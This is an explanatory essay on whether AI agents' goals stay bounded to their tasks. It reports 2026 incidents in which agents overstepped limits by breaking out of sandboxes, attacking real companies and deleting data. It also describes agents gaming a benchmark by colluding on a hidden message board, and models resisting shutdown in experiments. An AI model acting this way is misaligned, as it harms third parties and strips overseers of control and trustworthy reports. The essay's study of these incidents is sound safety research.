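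Suppose the test has an 80% chance of passing if the agent stays on and a 30% chance if it is shut down, perhaps because a colleague might fix it. If the chance of a shutdown is 50%, the test has a 55% chance of passing. If the agent can cut the chance of a shutdown to 10%, it raises the test's chance of passing to 75%. The agent's goal ends with the task, but until then it has as much reason to interfere with a shutdown as the project agent would have on that night's work alone.

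Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, who picks up something unpleasant on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it once asked. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. Some such agents would violate Thornley's assumption about interfering with the button, because they would care about whether they obeyed as well as about the result. The theorem doesn't settle the practical question of whether training can reliably produce such a preference.

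Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers fixing five tests to fixing four if both runs end at six. But it has no preference between a run that ends at two and a run that ends at six, however many tests it fixes in each.

Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose the agent were exactly indifferent between fixing three tests by two o'clock and fixing five tests by six o'clock. Since it prefers fixing six tests by six o'clock to fixing five, it would also prefer fixing six by six o'clock to fixing three by two o'clock, and it would again have a reason to prevent a shutdown. Thornley's agent is more like someone who can't decide between careers as a lawyer and a musician. An extra £100 on the lawyer's salary would decide the choice for someone who was exactly indifferent,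 but it doesn't for this person.

The agent decides whether to interfere with the button by comparing the results separately for each length of run. If blocking the button takes half an hour, the agent would fix fewer tests whether the run ends at two o'clock or at six, so it doesn't block the button. If blocking didn't reduce the number of tests fixed, the agent would have no reason to choose either option and might block the button at random, so developers would want interference always to reduce that number.

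Thornley's proposal, an agent with no preference about when its run ends, is another route to what bounded goals are supposed to achieve. It also addresses resistance to shutdown before the task ends, which a bounded goal does not. But it doesn't cover everything that a bounded goal does. A stolen password makes the agent more productive whether the run ends at two or at six, so Thornley's agent could still try to get one. Developers could combine the two approaches by giving an agent a goal that ends with the task and no preference about when the run ends. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make agents perform worse. He thinks researchers need a better idea of how common resistance to shutdown is before deciding whether to accept that loss.

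### Keeping the bound in place

A budget is easier to enforce than a bounded goal, but it isn't a substitute for one. *The advantage of not being open-ended* gives the example of asking an AI system to improve a chess program as much as it can. The system may decide to improve itself first, and nobody can easily predict for how long. The essay proposes dividing the work into phases. The system gets 10,000 processor cycles to write a proposal for splitting a further 10,000,000 between improving itself and improving the chess program, and then waits for approval. A less capable system can check a simple proposal like this.

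A commenter on the essay objects that the goal is still open-ended if a chess program can always get better. The system then has a reason to look for ways around the budget, such as building a successor on another computer, exploiting a bug or persuading someone to raise the limit, and the designers can only hope that it doesn't find one. A goal that needs only limited resources is better, such as winning 60% of chess games against a particular opponent. Even then, the system may be able to raise its chance of success by ignoring the budget.

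A bounded agent can cause the same problem by starting a helper whose goal has no end, like the one that kept speeding up the search index. In the threshold calculation, such a helper has unlimited steps remaining, so spending many steps gaining power can make sense for it, even though it never would for the agent that started it.

People can also remove the bound. Carlsmith shares critics' worry that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term agent into a dangerous long-term one, for instance by repeatedly asking it for the next step towards some distant aim. He adds that many things become dangerous with the wrong instructions, and that this possibility doesn't make a short-term agent as risky as one that already has a long-term goal.

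Researchers disagree more about whether training can produce a bounded goal. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman are optimistic that it can in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They imagine a model that earns a reward for each piece of software that passes its tests, and later also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score for it, and then score highly on everything afterwards. They think the fear that it would do this is unfounded, because training rewarded each task separately and never the total. The MONA experiment on test writing fits this view.

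But as the gold coin example shows, training that ignores later outcomes can still produce a model with goals about them. Barak and Edelman accept in a footnote that short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals, but argue that avoiding this should be easier than aligning an AI that is meant to have long-term goals. They also argue that short-term training will consistently produce a long-term goal only if that goal is connected with what the training rewards.

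Critics describe how training an agent to be honest could lengthen its horizon. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for how well its software runs in the first hour of use. The agent could earn the reward by hiding faults, deleting error logs or faking user reports. Weeks later, the company discovers some of these tricks and trains the agent not to use them. The agent may learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people will discover later. In the second case, it has to give weight to what happens weeks later, not just in the first hour.

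This can happen even if nobody trains on the discoveries directly. For example, a company might have 100 candidate models, of which 95 have short-term goals and get caught tampering, while five have long-term goals and behave well for now. If the company keeps the best-behaved models, it keeps those five. Managers would have reason to deal with the cause if tampering hurt the company's own business, as they do with dishonest accounting. But if a cheap fix makes the visible problem go away and the remaining risk falls mostly on the public, they have little reason to look further. The scenario is speculative, but it shows a specific way ordinary commercial training could undo a bound.

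### Whether people would choose bounded agents

Even a reliable bound on an agent's goals does little good if companies prefer agents without one. Barak and Edelman argue that companies need not have that preference. They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but doubt that such AIs will be the only powerful ones in several key fields. Humans would have the help of AIs with short-term goals, so the relevant competition is between a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and a company run entirely by AI.

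Their term "short-term" does not mean quite the same thing as "task-scoped". They call a goal long-term if it requires planning on a scale comparable to taking over the world. Designing a bridge or writing software to a specification is short-term in their sense, since others can judge the product on its own merits. Raising a company's market value over a decade is long-term, since nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until its results are known.

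Their main reason is that intelligence helps less as the time horizon grows. Weather models are much better than simple rules a few days ahead, but the advantage disappears further out because small uncertainties multiply. They think business and politics are similar. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which the chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors.

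The Swedish figures are weak evidence. Chief executives also rely on experience and on skills that the tests don't measure, and those in the sample earned about three times as much as the doctors, which suggests that their employers think their decisions matter. The weather analogy also has a gap, because a long-term plan doesn't need an accurate ten-year forecast if the planner can adjust it along the way. One reader of the essay adds that an AI needs to find only *one* long-term strategy that humans can't match. Another says that long-term vision matters in science too. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

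Barak and Edelman also expected long-horizon training to be hard. If each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent finishes a 20-step task about 36% of the time but a 100-step task only 0.6% of the time, so on long tasks it rarely earns a reward to learn from. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model and reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train agents for coding and many other tasks, and some of those agents now work for days at a time. This obstacle has held back progress much less than the essay suggested, although such work is still very different from running a company for ten years.

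Competition could also defeat the argument even if long-term systems had only a modest advantage. If training over long horizons helped only as much as a 50% increase in computing power, most companies might still choose it. Barak and Edelman's argument holds only if bounded agents are nearly as good, or if rules and customs make people accept slightly worse ones.

Carlsmith offers a different reason for hope, which is that people may be able to get long-term results from agents with short-term goals. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but don't know how. You ask an AI for a plan, then for each next step as events unfold. The AI's only goal is to get the reward you give for its latest suggestion. If you can recognise good steps, its best way to earn that reward is to suggest steps that actually lead to the billion dollars, so it can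 help you reach your long-term goal without having that goal itself.

This works only if the AI can't seize control of the reward and people can tell good steps from bad ones. When people can't tell them apart, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work, a milder failure than plans for a takeover. He thinks much safety research could proceed this way, since models can find bugs, run short experiments and write papers without caring about anything beyond the next review. He grants that some necessary tasks may be too hard for people to check, that developers may lack the control over goals that the method requires, and that training an agent directly on the long-term result may work better.

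Bounded goals can also conflict with developers' other aims. A company that trains a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. A strictly task-scoped agent would give that explosion no weight. Carlsmith answers that people can consider the long-term effects when they review the agent's proposals. Developers could also forbid certain actions, so that the agent refuses to help with bombs without having to care about what happens in ten years. Neither method would catch a harm that nobody had thought of, but an agent that cared about the future might.

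A related approach, called bounded AI, limits a system's abilities instead of its goals. Designers would aim for a system that is capable enough to do valuable work in one field but too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. They would also limit its effects inside and outside that field, and make sure people could interrupt it before any damage spread. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that such a system can be very useful. It couldn't take over anything, whatever its goals were, so the approach doesn't require knowing those goals.

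Bounded AI might be viable for problems like protein folding, but it is hard to extend to the developer's coding agent. An agent that can find and fix faults in any program can probably also find faults to exploit, and useful and dangerous abilities overlap in medical research too. Supporters of bounded AI rule out using it to automate AI safety research as a whole, because people don't yet understand that field well enough to say which effects would be safe. They were encouraged by the uneven abilities of models in early 2025, when a model could answer PhD-level questions but still play noughts and crosses badly. Such gaps may not last as general models improve.

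Most companies will probably give agents whatever horizon works best at the time, and that horizon has been getting longer. These choices don't show how much companies would lose by keeping the horizon short. Researchers could test this by giving people a year-long project and seeing how well they complete it using only agents trained on a day's work at a time.

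## Agents that stayed on task and still did harm

A bounded goal removes an agent's reasons to cause trouble after its task ends, but has much less effect on what the agent does before then. In 2026, agents working on assigned tasks broke into other people's systems, and the companies that ran them published unusually detailed accounts. Most of these agents seem to have been pursuing little more than a solution to the task, so the incidents are evidence of how much protection a bounded goal gives.

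### A model that kept trying

In July 2026, OpenAI described problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, so its persistence was useful. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed-off environment in which an agent runs. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

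In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, an office messaging service, but the benchmark's rules called for posting them on the public site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rules, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, and published the result. Earlier models had given up on that step. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the idea. Nothing in this episode suggests that the model had any goal beyond the benchmark.

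OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. Some unwanted actions may therefore happen because the model has partly forgotten an instruction after many hours, rather than because it decided the task mattered more. The model stayed aligned for longer when OpenAI trained it to remember instructions better.

OpenAI paused access to the model while it made this and other changes. It built new tests from the failures it had seen and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can pause it, because steps that are each acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. It then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, many of the model's processes had frozen, and the model issued a command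 to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before taking effect. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

### Four break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Each model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, where it had to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text, called the flag. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The incidents covered seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

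| Model | What went wrong with the task | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan depended on a public software library | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database | The session timed out while it prepared another attempt |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down partway through | Attacked neighbouring systems and got into one | It recognised a real company and stopped the attack |
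| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and copied and deleted user data | It lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Broke into an outside system and read one person's details | It ran out of tokens |

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. The clearest case is the early version of Opus 4.6, which tried to quit the exercise when it lost its target and seven more times after that, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the quit command from working. An agent that wanted access to other people's computers for its own sake would be unlikely to have kept trying to quit. Mythos 5 did look for money, but only to pay for something its plan required.

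As Anthropic describes the incidents, none of the models found its flag, so the incidents don't show what the models would have done after succeeding.

Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. On 30 July it called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation and seemed to believe it. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. The September assessment calls these faults biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

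### What made the models stop

Much of the new diagnosis relies on resampling, in which the investigators changed something in the record of a run, restarted the model from that point and counted how often it took the same action. They also used follow-up questions and tools for reading the model's internal activity, which have their own limits.

Mistaking the internet for a simulation does not seem to fully explain why Mythos 5 went ahead with its plan. The investigators added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the plan. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet reduced that rate to zero. Even then, the model searched for a simulated place to carry out the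 same plan in 22% of runs.

The model could also recognise the evidence that the systems were real. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement about 1% of the time.

Opus 4.7 responded more to whether access was permitted than to evidence that the company was real. It already described the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. With the record unchanged, it went on to interact with the company's system in 69% of runs. Adding evidence that the business was years old barely changed the rate, to 67%. A notice that access was forbidden cut it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading. An explicit note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

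The timing of an instruction also made a large difference. The investigators inserted a reminder at different points before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
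| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns are a tiny part of a run with more than 1,800 actions, so forgetting over a long run is unlikely to explain the drop. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model's own continued activity outweighs the instruction, and saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the research model. This fits the stock-trading experiments on goal drift, where the record of an agent's past actions mattered more than how far back the instructions were. A momentum effect would also mean that resampling may overstate how readily a model would *start* to misbehave, because the record already contains misbehaviour for it to continue.

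The research model stopped on its own after recognising a real company, but this seems to have been partly luck. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in every further ten actions, it would still be going after 100 actions about 57% of the time. Anthropic also considers it possible that the decisions are not independent, in which case the model might never stop.

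The investigators got much better results when they changed the instructions to let the research model end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model then always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When they restarted it from a later point, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. An option to stop honestly, like the one that gave partial credit for reporting an unfixable fault, seems to help most before an agent has settled on another plan.

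### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The largest incident of the summer took place between 11 and 13 July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, running with its usual safeguards reduced, played a smaller part.

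The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to attack a program through one specified weakness. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, many of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found or helped to build an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. For 97 of them, the reasons included how the benchmark would score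 them, and for 89, getting solutions or records of other attempts. The agents considered it a risk that a grader would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating, but OpenAI ran no such check.

Many of the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so.

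OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. Extra time could account for part of such an increase, even if what an agent is willing to do stays the same. If an agent has a 1% chance in any hour of finding a harmful shortcut and taking it, the chance that it does so at least once is about 10% over ten hours and 29% over 34 hours.

OpenAI has also described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The actions were misaligned with the benchmark's purpose, which was to measure skill at a particular kind of attack. But if the agents' goal was a passing score, they were still pursuing it when they attacked Hugging Face.

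An agent with a strictly task-scoped goal may share information to get something useful in return, but it has no reason to care what other agents learn after its own task is over. Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to reconcile with such a goal. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the results. Some arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended, and one called this altruistic because it would never see the result.

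The sacrifices are weaker evidence than they appear because many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. If an agent is certain to fail, a task-scoped goal gives it no reason to refuse a request for help or to agree to one, so something else must explain why it helps.

Training is a plausible source of this behaviour. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, but later discovered that some had learned during training to use improvised channels. Training then reinforced the habit. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more common. METR says that agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. If so, an agent's task could have grown to include whatever other agents asked of it.

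Agents that still had something to lose are more informative, and their behavior varied. One invented a way to send back information about the scoring, but removed its own version minutes before submitting because the risk to its task seemed too high. Another had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run for the group's benefit. It agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

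A strictly task-scoped goal therefore doesn't explain the behavior of all the agents. Some may have had a somewhat wider goal, such as getting passing scores for every agent on the board. That goal would outlast an agent's own run but could still end with the benchmark, so it needn't be open-ended. A beyond-episode reward seeker would have a similar goal, because it also values the rewards of other instances. But a trained habit of cooperating would produce much the same messages.

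The evidence can't settle this. METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. A large share of the agents also stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, so there is no record of how they behaved after finishing their tasks, which might have been the most revealing evidence.

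### The case that isolation failed

These incidents can also be read as engineering failures that reveal little about the agents' goals. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. None of its prompts specified which systems were in scope, and they told the model it had no internet access but didn't forbid it from using the internet. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase such limits as instructions and to check beforehand that each exercise can be solved.

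OpenAI similarly calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents. In later tests on ExploitGym, the software and system prompt from OpenAI's products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

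Better isolation would probably have prevented most of the damage. But OpenAI's agents broke through their isolation, whereas Anthropic's models found the connection already open. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions.

Isolation also can't explain why models with the same opportunity behave differently. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly concluded that the environment was fake. The gap between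 the models is more reliable than the rates.

The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data work that required crossing a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* describes an experimental OpenAI agent that, during training, exploited a weakness in an Australian government health statistics service to continue its work. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls the July attack a major warning shot.

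Many useful agents can't be completely isolated. The developer's overnight coding agent has to read her files and run her programs, and it may need to download software. Each of these permissions gives it a way to do damage while it works on a single test.

### Limits on outcomes and limits on means

Limiting which outcomes matter to an agent doesn't limit the methods it will use. If only finding the flag counts, the agent has no reason to avoid deleting a stranger's account or causing damage that appears later.

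The OpenAI agents caused such damage. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material from the earlier attacks and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. The access lasted beyond the runs that had first obtained it, whether or not any of those agents had goals about what happened afterwards.

Strong persistence is a risk of its own, even when an agent's goal is narrow. A persistent agent tries the ordinary methods and then looks for others, such as a break-in. If the task is impossible, the ordinary methods all fail and only the others are left. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle seldom gets as far as considering them.

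Anthropic has some evidence that training can strengthen this combination. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to take harmful actions to do so. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, it carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models did.

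Bounded goals still have value, because a model that wanted lasting power could have tried to hide its access and keep it for later. Anthropic saw no attempt at concealment. But preventing harm during a task also requires limits on the agent's methods and a disposition to stop when no permitted method works.

Developers can train for that disposition, although it may seem to conflict with usefulness. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on early versions of environments meant to teach appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The other was trained without them, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and was also penalised for unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving the environments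 out was a mistake and doubts that they were a major cause of the laziness. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider range of these environments averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

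## What behaviour can show about an agent's goal scope

We can infer little about goal scope from the incidents of 2026, because investigators never saw what the agents did after their tasks ended. Watching the agents more closely during their tasks would not have helped much.

### Why identical logs stay ambiguous

Suppose an observer records everything an agent does between midnight and six. Take two goals, G₁ and G₂, that put the available actions in the same order in every situation the agent meets during those hours. Suppose also that the agent's choices depend only on this order and on beliefs and skills that are the same under either goal. At each step, the agent is then exactly as likely to take a given action under G₁ as under G₂. The probability of the whole log is the product of these step-by-step probabilities and those of the events around the agent, so

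P(log | G₁) = P(log | G₂)

and by Bayes' rule

P(G₁ | log) / P(G₂ | log) = P(G₁) / P(G₂)

The observer's odds are the same at the end of the night as they were at the start. A thousand more such nights wouldn't change them, because each night multiplies the odds by 1.

The developer's three agents fit this description, since all three goals favour the same edits while the test is failing. If she thought in the evening that her agent was three times as likely to be the test agent as the project agent, she should still think so in the morning. She may have good grounds for those odds, such as knowledge of how the company trained the model, but the log is not further evidence for them.

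The argument has one loophole, because real agents make mistakes and may make fewer when more is at stake. Suppose an agent chooses between a good edit and a bad one with probabilities proportional to exp(β × value), where β is its reliability. With β = 2, an agent that values the good edit 1 point above the bad one picks it 88% of the time. A project agent with the same β, for which this test matters a tenth as much, picks it 55% of the time. But a test agent with β = 0.2 would also pick it 55% of the time, so the observer can't tell whether the agent has a wider goal or is less reliable.

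### What chosen experiments can identify

An experimenter can learn more by putting the agent in situations where the goals favour different actions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to square *x*. It may want only *x*, or it may also place a smaller value on square *y* and pass through it whenever a shortest path allows. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route can reveal that it values *y*. In another maze, it goes to *y* instead of *x* when *x* is at least eleven steps away and *y* is at most four.

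Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the agent's world at will needs few experiments to learn how much the agent values each state relative to the others. She first lets the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, until she finds the states it values most and least. Then, for every other state, she offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent's preference switches. With 1,024 states, she needs ten rounds to find the best state, ten more to find the worst, and seven rounds of gambles to place all the rest on a scale from 0 to 1 to within 0.01.

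This procedure would not measure a goal's horizon. Each choice is between two lasting situations, so an agent that discounts the future steeply chooses the same way as one that hardly discounts it. To learn how far ahead an agent's goal extends, the experimenter has to offer it a choice between a smaller gain now and a larger one later.

The proof also assumes that the agent always acts optimally. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* adds that the agent must be able to see its whole situation and carry its goal over perfectly to new environments. The paper doubts that language model agents meet these conditions.

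Wrong assumptions about an agent can lead to wrong conclusions about its goal. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. A method that assumes the agent chooses perfectly is not guaranteed to find the right goal if the agent departs from that assumption in any way. A method that allows for random errors can still identify which behaviour would be best for the agent, as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other. But none of the standard methods is robust to a wrong discount factor, the part of the model that describes the agent's horizon.

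For example, suppose an agent chooses 1 point now over 2 points in ten steps' time. If its discount factor is 0.9, this choice makes sense because the later reward is worth only 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7, now. An investigator who assumes a factor of 0.99 calculates that the later reward is worth 1.8 now. She wrongly concludes that the agent doesn't much want that reward, when it does want it but not that far ahead. Skalse and Abate's result concerns exact recovery of the agent's best policies, and they expect a slightly wrong factor to cause only slight errors. Their later work, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), extends the analysis to agents that don't discount at a fixed rate, as humans often don't. Such an agent may plan to wait for a larger reward but then take a smaller one when the smaller one is close, so a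 single test of its patience could mislead.

Even an investigator who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works on its present patients. One helps 60% of them and the other 40%. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the system has seen. In one, the first treatment would help 80% of the new patients and the second 20%. In the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. The system's past choices don't reveal which model it uses, so nobody can predict which treatment it will pick.

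Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, then its past behaviour cannot rule out any action. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities. The same problem affects tests of scope. If the project agent does nothing when it hears that the company will cancel the project, it may simply believe that interfering would fail.

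### Tests that would separate the three agents

The table gives four situations in which the developer's three agents have reasons to act differently.

| Situation | Test agent | Session agent | Project agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test passes at two, with four hours of budget left | Has no reason to do anything more | Starts on tomorrow's documentation | Does whatever helps the project most |
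| Slightly worse odds tonight would bring better odds in next month's session | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts if the gain is large enough |
| The developer calls off the test at three | Loses interest in it | Turns to her other requests | May look for another way to get the fix in |
| Another instance takes over at four | Passes on what this test needs | Also passes on what the session needs | Also passes on what later sessions need |

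Spare budget is the easiest of these to arrange but the hardest to interpret. An agent that keeps working after two may have a wider goal, but it may also be rechecking its work out of doubt, stuck in a loop, or doing a little extra from trained habit. An agent that stops may have learned to finish promptly. Either behaviour is consistent with a strictly task-scoped goal. A pattern across many runs would be more informative, especially if the extra work consistently benefited either the session or the project.

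Offering the agent a later gain in exchange for a loss now is a more precise test, because the agent has to choose while the task still matters. Suppose it can spend part of the night building a tool that lowers tonight's chance of success by 5 percentage points and raises the chance in next month's session by 10. If *w* is the weight it gives to next month's result relative to tonight's, it should accept when 0.10 × *w* > 0.05, so accepting suggests that *w* is above 0.5. If it refuses even when the later gain is 50 points, *w* is probably below 0.1. However, an agent might accept because it thinks the developer would want it to. It might refuse because it doubts that next month's session will take place, or because it wants its goals to look limited to the task. No one seems to have published this test, or the one with spare budget, for language model agents.

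*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In two conditions, the rules permitted the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one. The models took it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped and in 1 of 210 when it didn't, so they were mostly not taking shortcuts out of habit. When the rules forbade the shortcut, blocking the official procedure raised use of the shortcut from 4 to 37 of 210 runs.

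A task-scoped goal is enough to explain these results, since the shortcuts served the current task. To test for a wider scope, researchers could add a condition where the shortcut is useless for the current task but would help in a later one. One of the seven tasks comes close to this, with an agent that answers support tickets and can leave hidden notes for future sessions instead of using the approved handover queue. Such notes were rare, since this task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases of shortcut-taking that the researchers counted across all conditions.

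Researchers have studied interruptions far more. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop at various points in records of coding work and noted what seven recent models did next. In one version, the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. The models resisted this version least in all three datasets, even though it contained no order to stop. In recorded sessions with real developers, they carried on or tried to delay in 0.3% of cases after a cancellation, compared with 2.7% after a plain instruction to stop.

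An agent with a task-scoped goal would show this difference, because a cancellation ends the goal while a plain instruction to stop leaves the task unfinished. But a project agent would also have little reason to pursue a fix that nobody will use. To tell the two apart, we would need to see whether the agent later tries to get the fix into the project by another route, and each trial ended too early to show that.

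Resistance to the other requests doesn't always indicate attachment to the task either. An agent that reads an order to stop mid-task can reasonably wonder who sent it, so Biyani and colleagues gave the models a way to check the sender's signature. On one benchmark, Claude Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of requests in earlier runs without this check, and with none when it could check. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which complied much more often in those earlier runs, also stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests planted in files it was reading. Some models still carried on after confirming that a request was genuine, and some gave unfinished work as the reason. Kimi K3 responded to a warning about its token budget by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

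A handover to another instance can help show whose success an agent cares about. A careful handover is weak evidence of wide scope, because even an agent that only wants a test fixed wants its successor to fix it. Unrequested advice about next month's release would suggest a wider goal, though a model that has read many handover notes may add such advice out of convention. An agent that seeks reward for all its instances would also help its successor, whether or not it cared about the project. An agent that obstructs the handover may want to stay in operation, or it may think the replacement is worse.

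A role swap can help separate those last two explanations. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model judges whether to replace one AI system with another. The model is the system in use in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. If it cites switching costs as a reason against replacement in the first role but dismisses the same costs in the second, its objection probably isn't about the costs. However, the test measures what a model argues for, which may differ from what it does when someone replaces it.

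### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

The best-known shutdown experiments show how hard it is to infer a motive from an action. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown and continued to further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When prompted to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 always did and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its resistance to 2% of runs.

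The models could have resisted to preserve themselves, to finish the problems, or because they couldn't tell which of two instructions mattered more. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind tried to separate these explanations with a similar set-up. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the problem that would shut it down.

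| What Gemini 2.5 Pro knew or faced | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing it came before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

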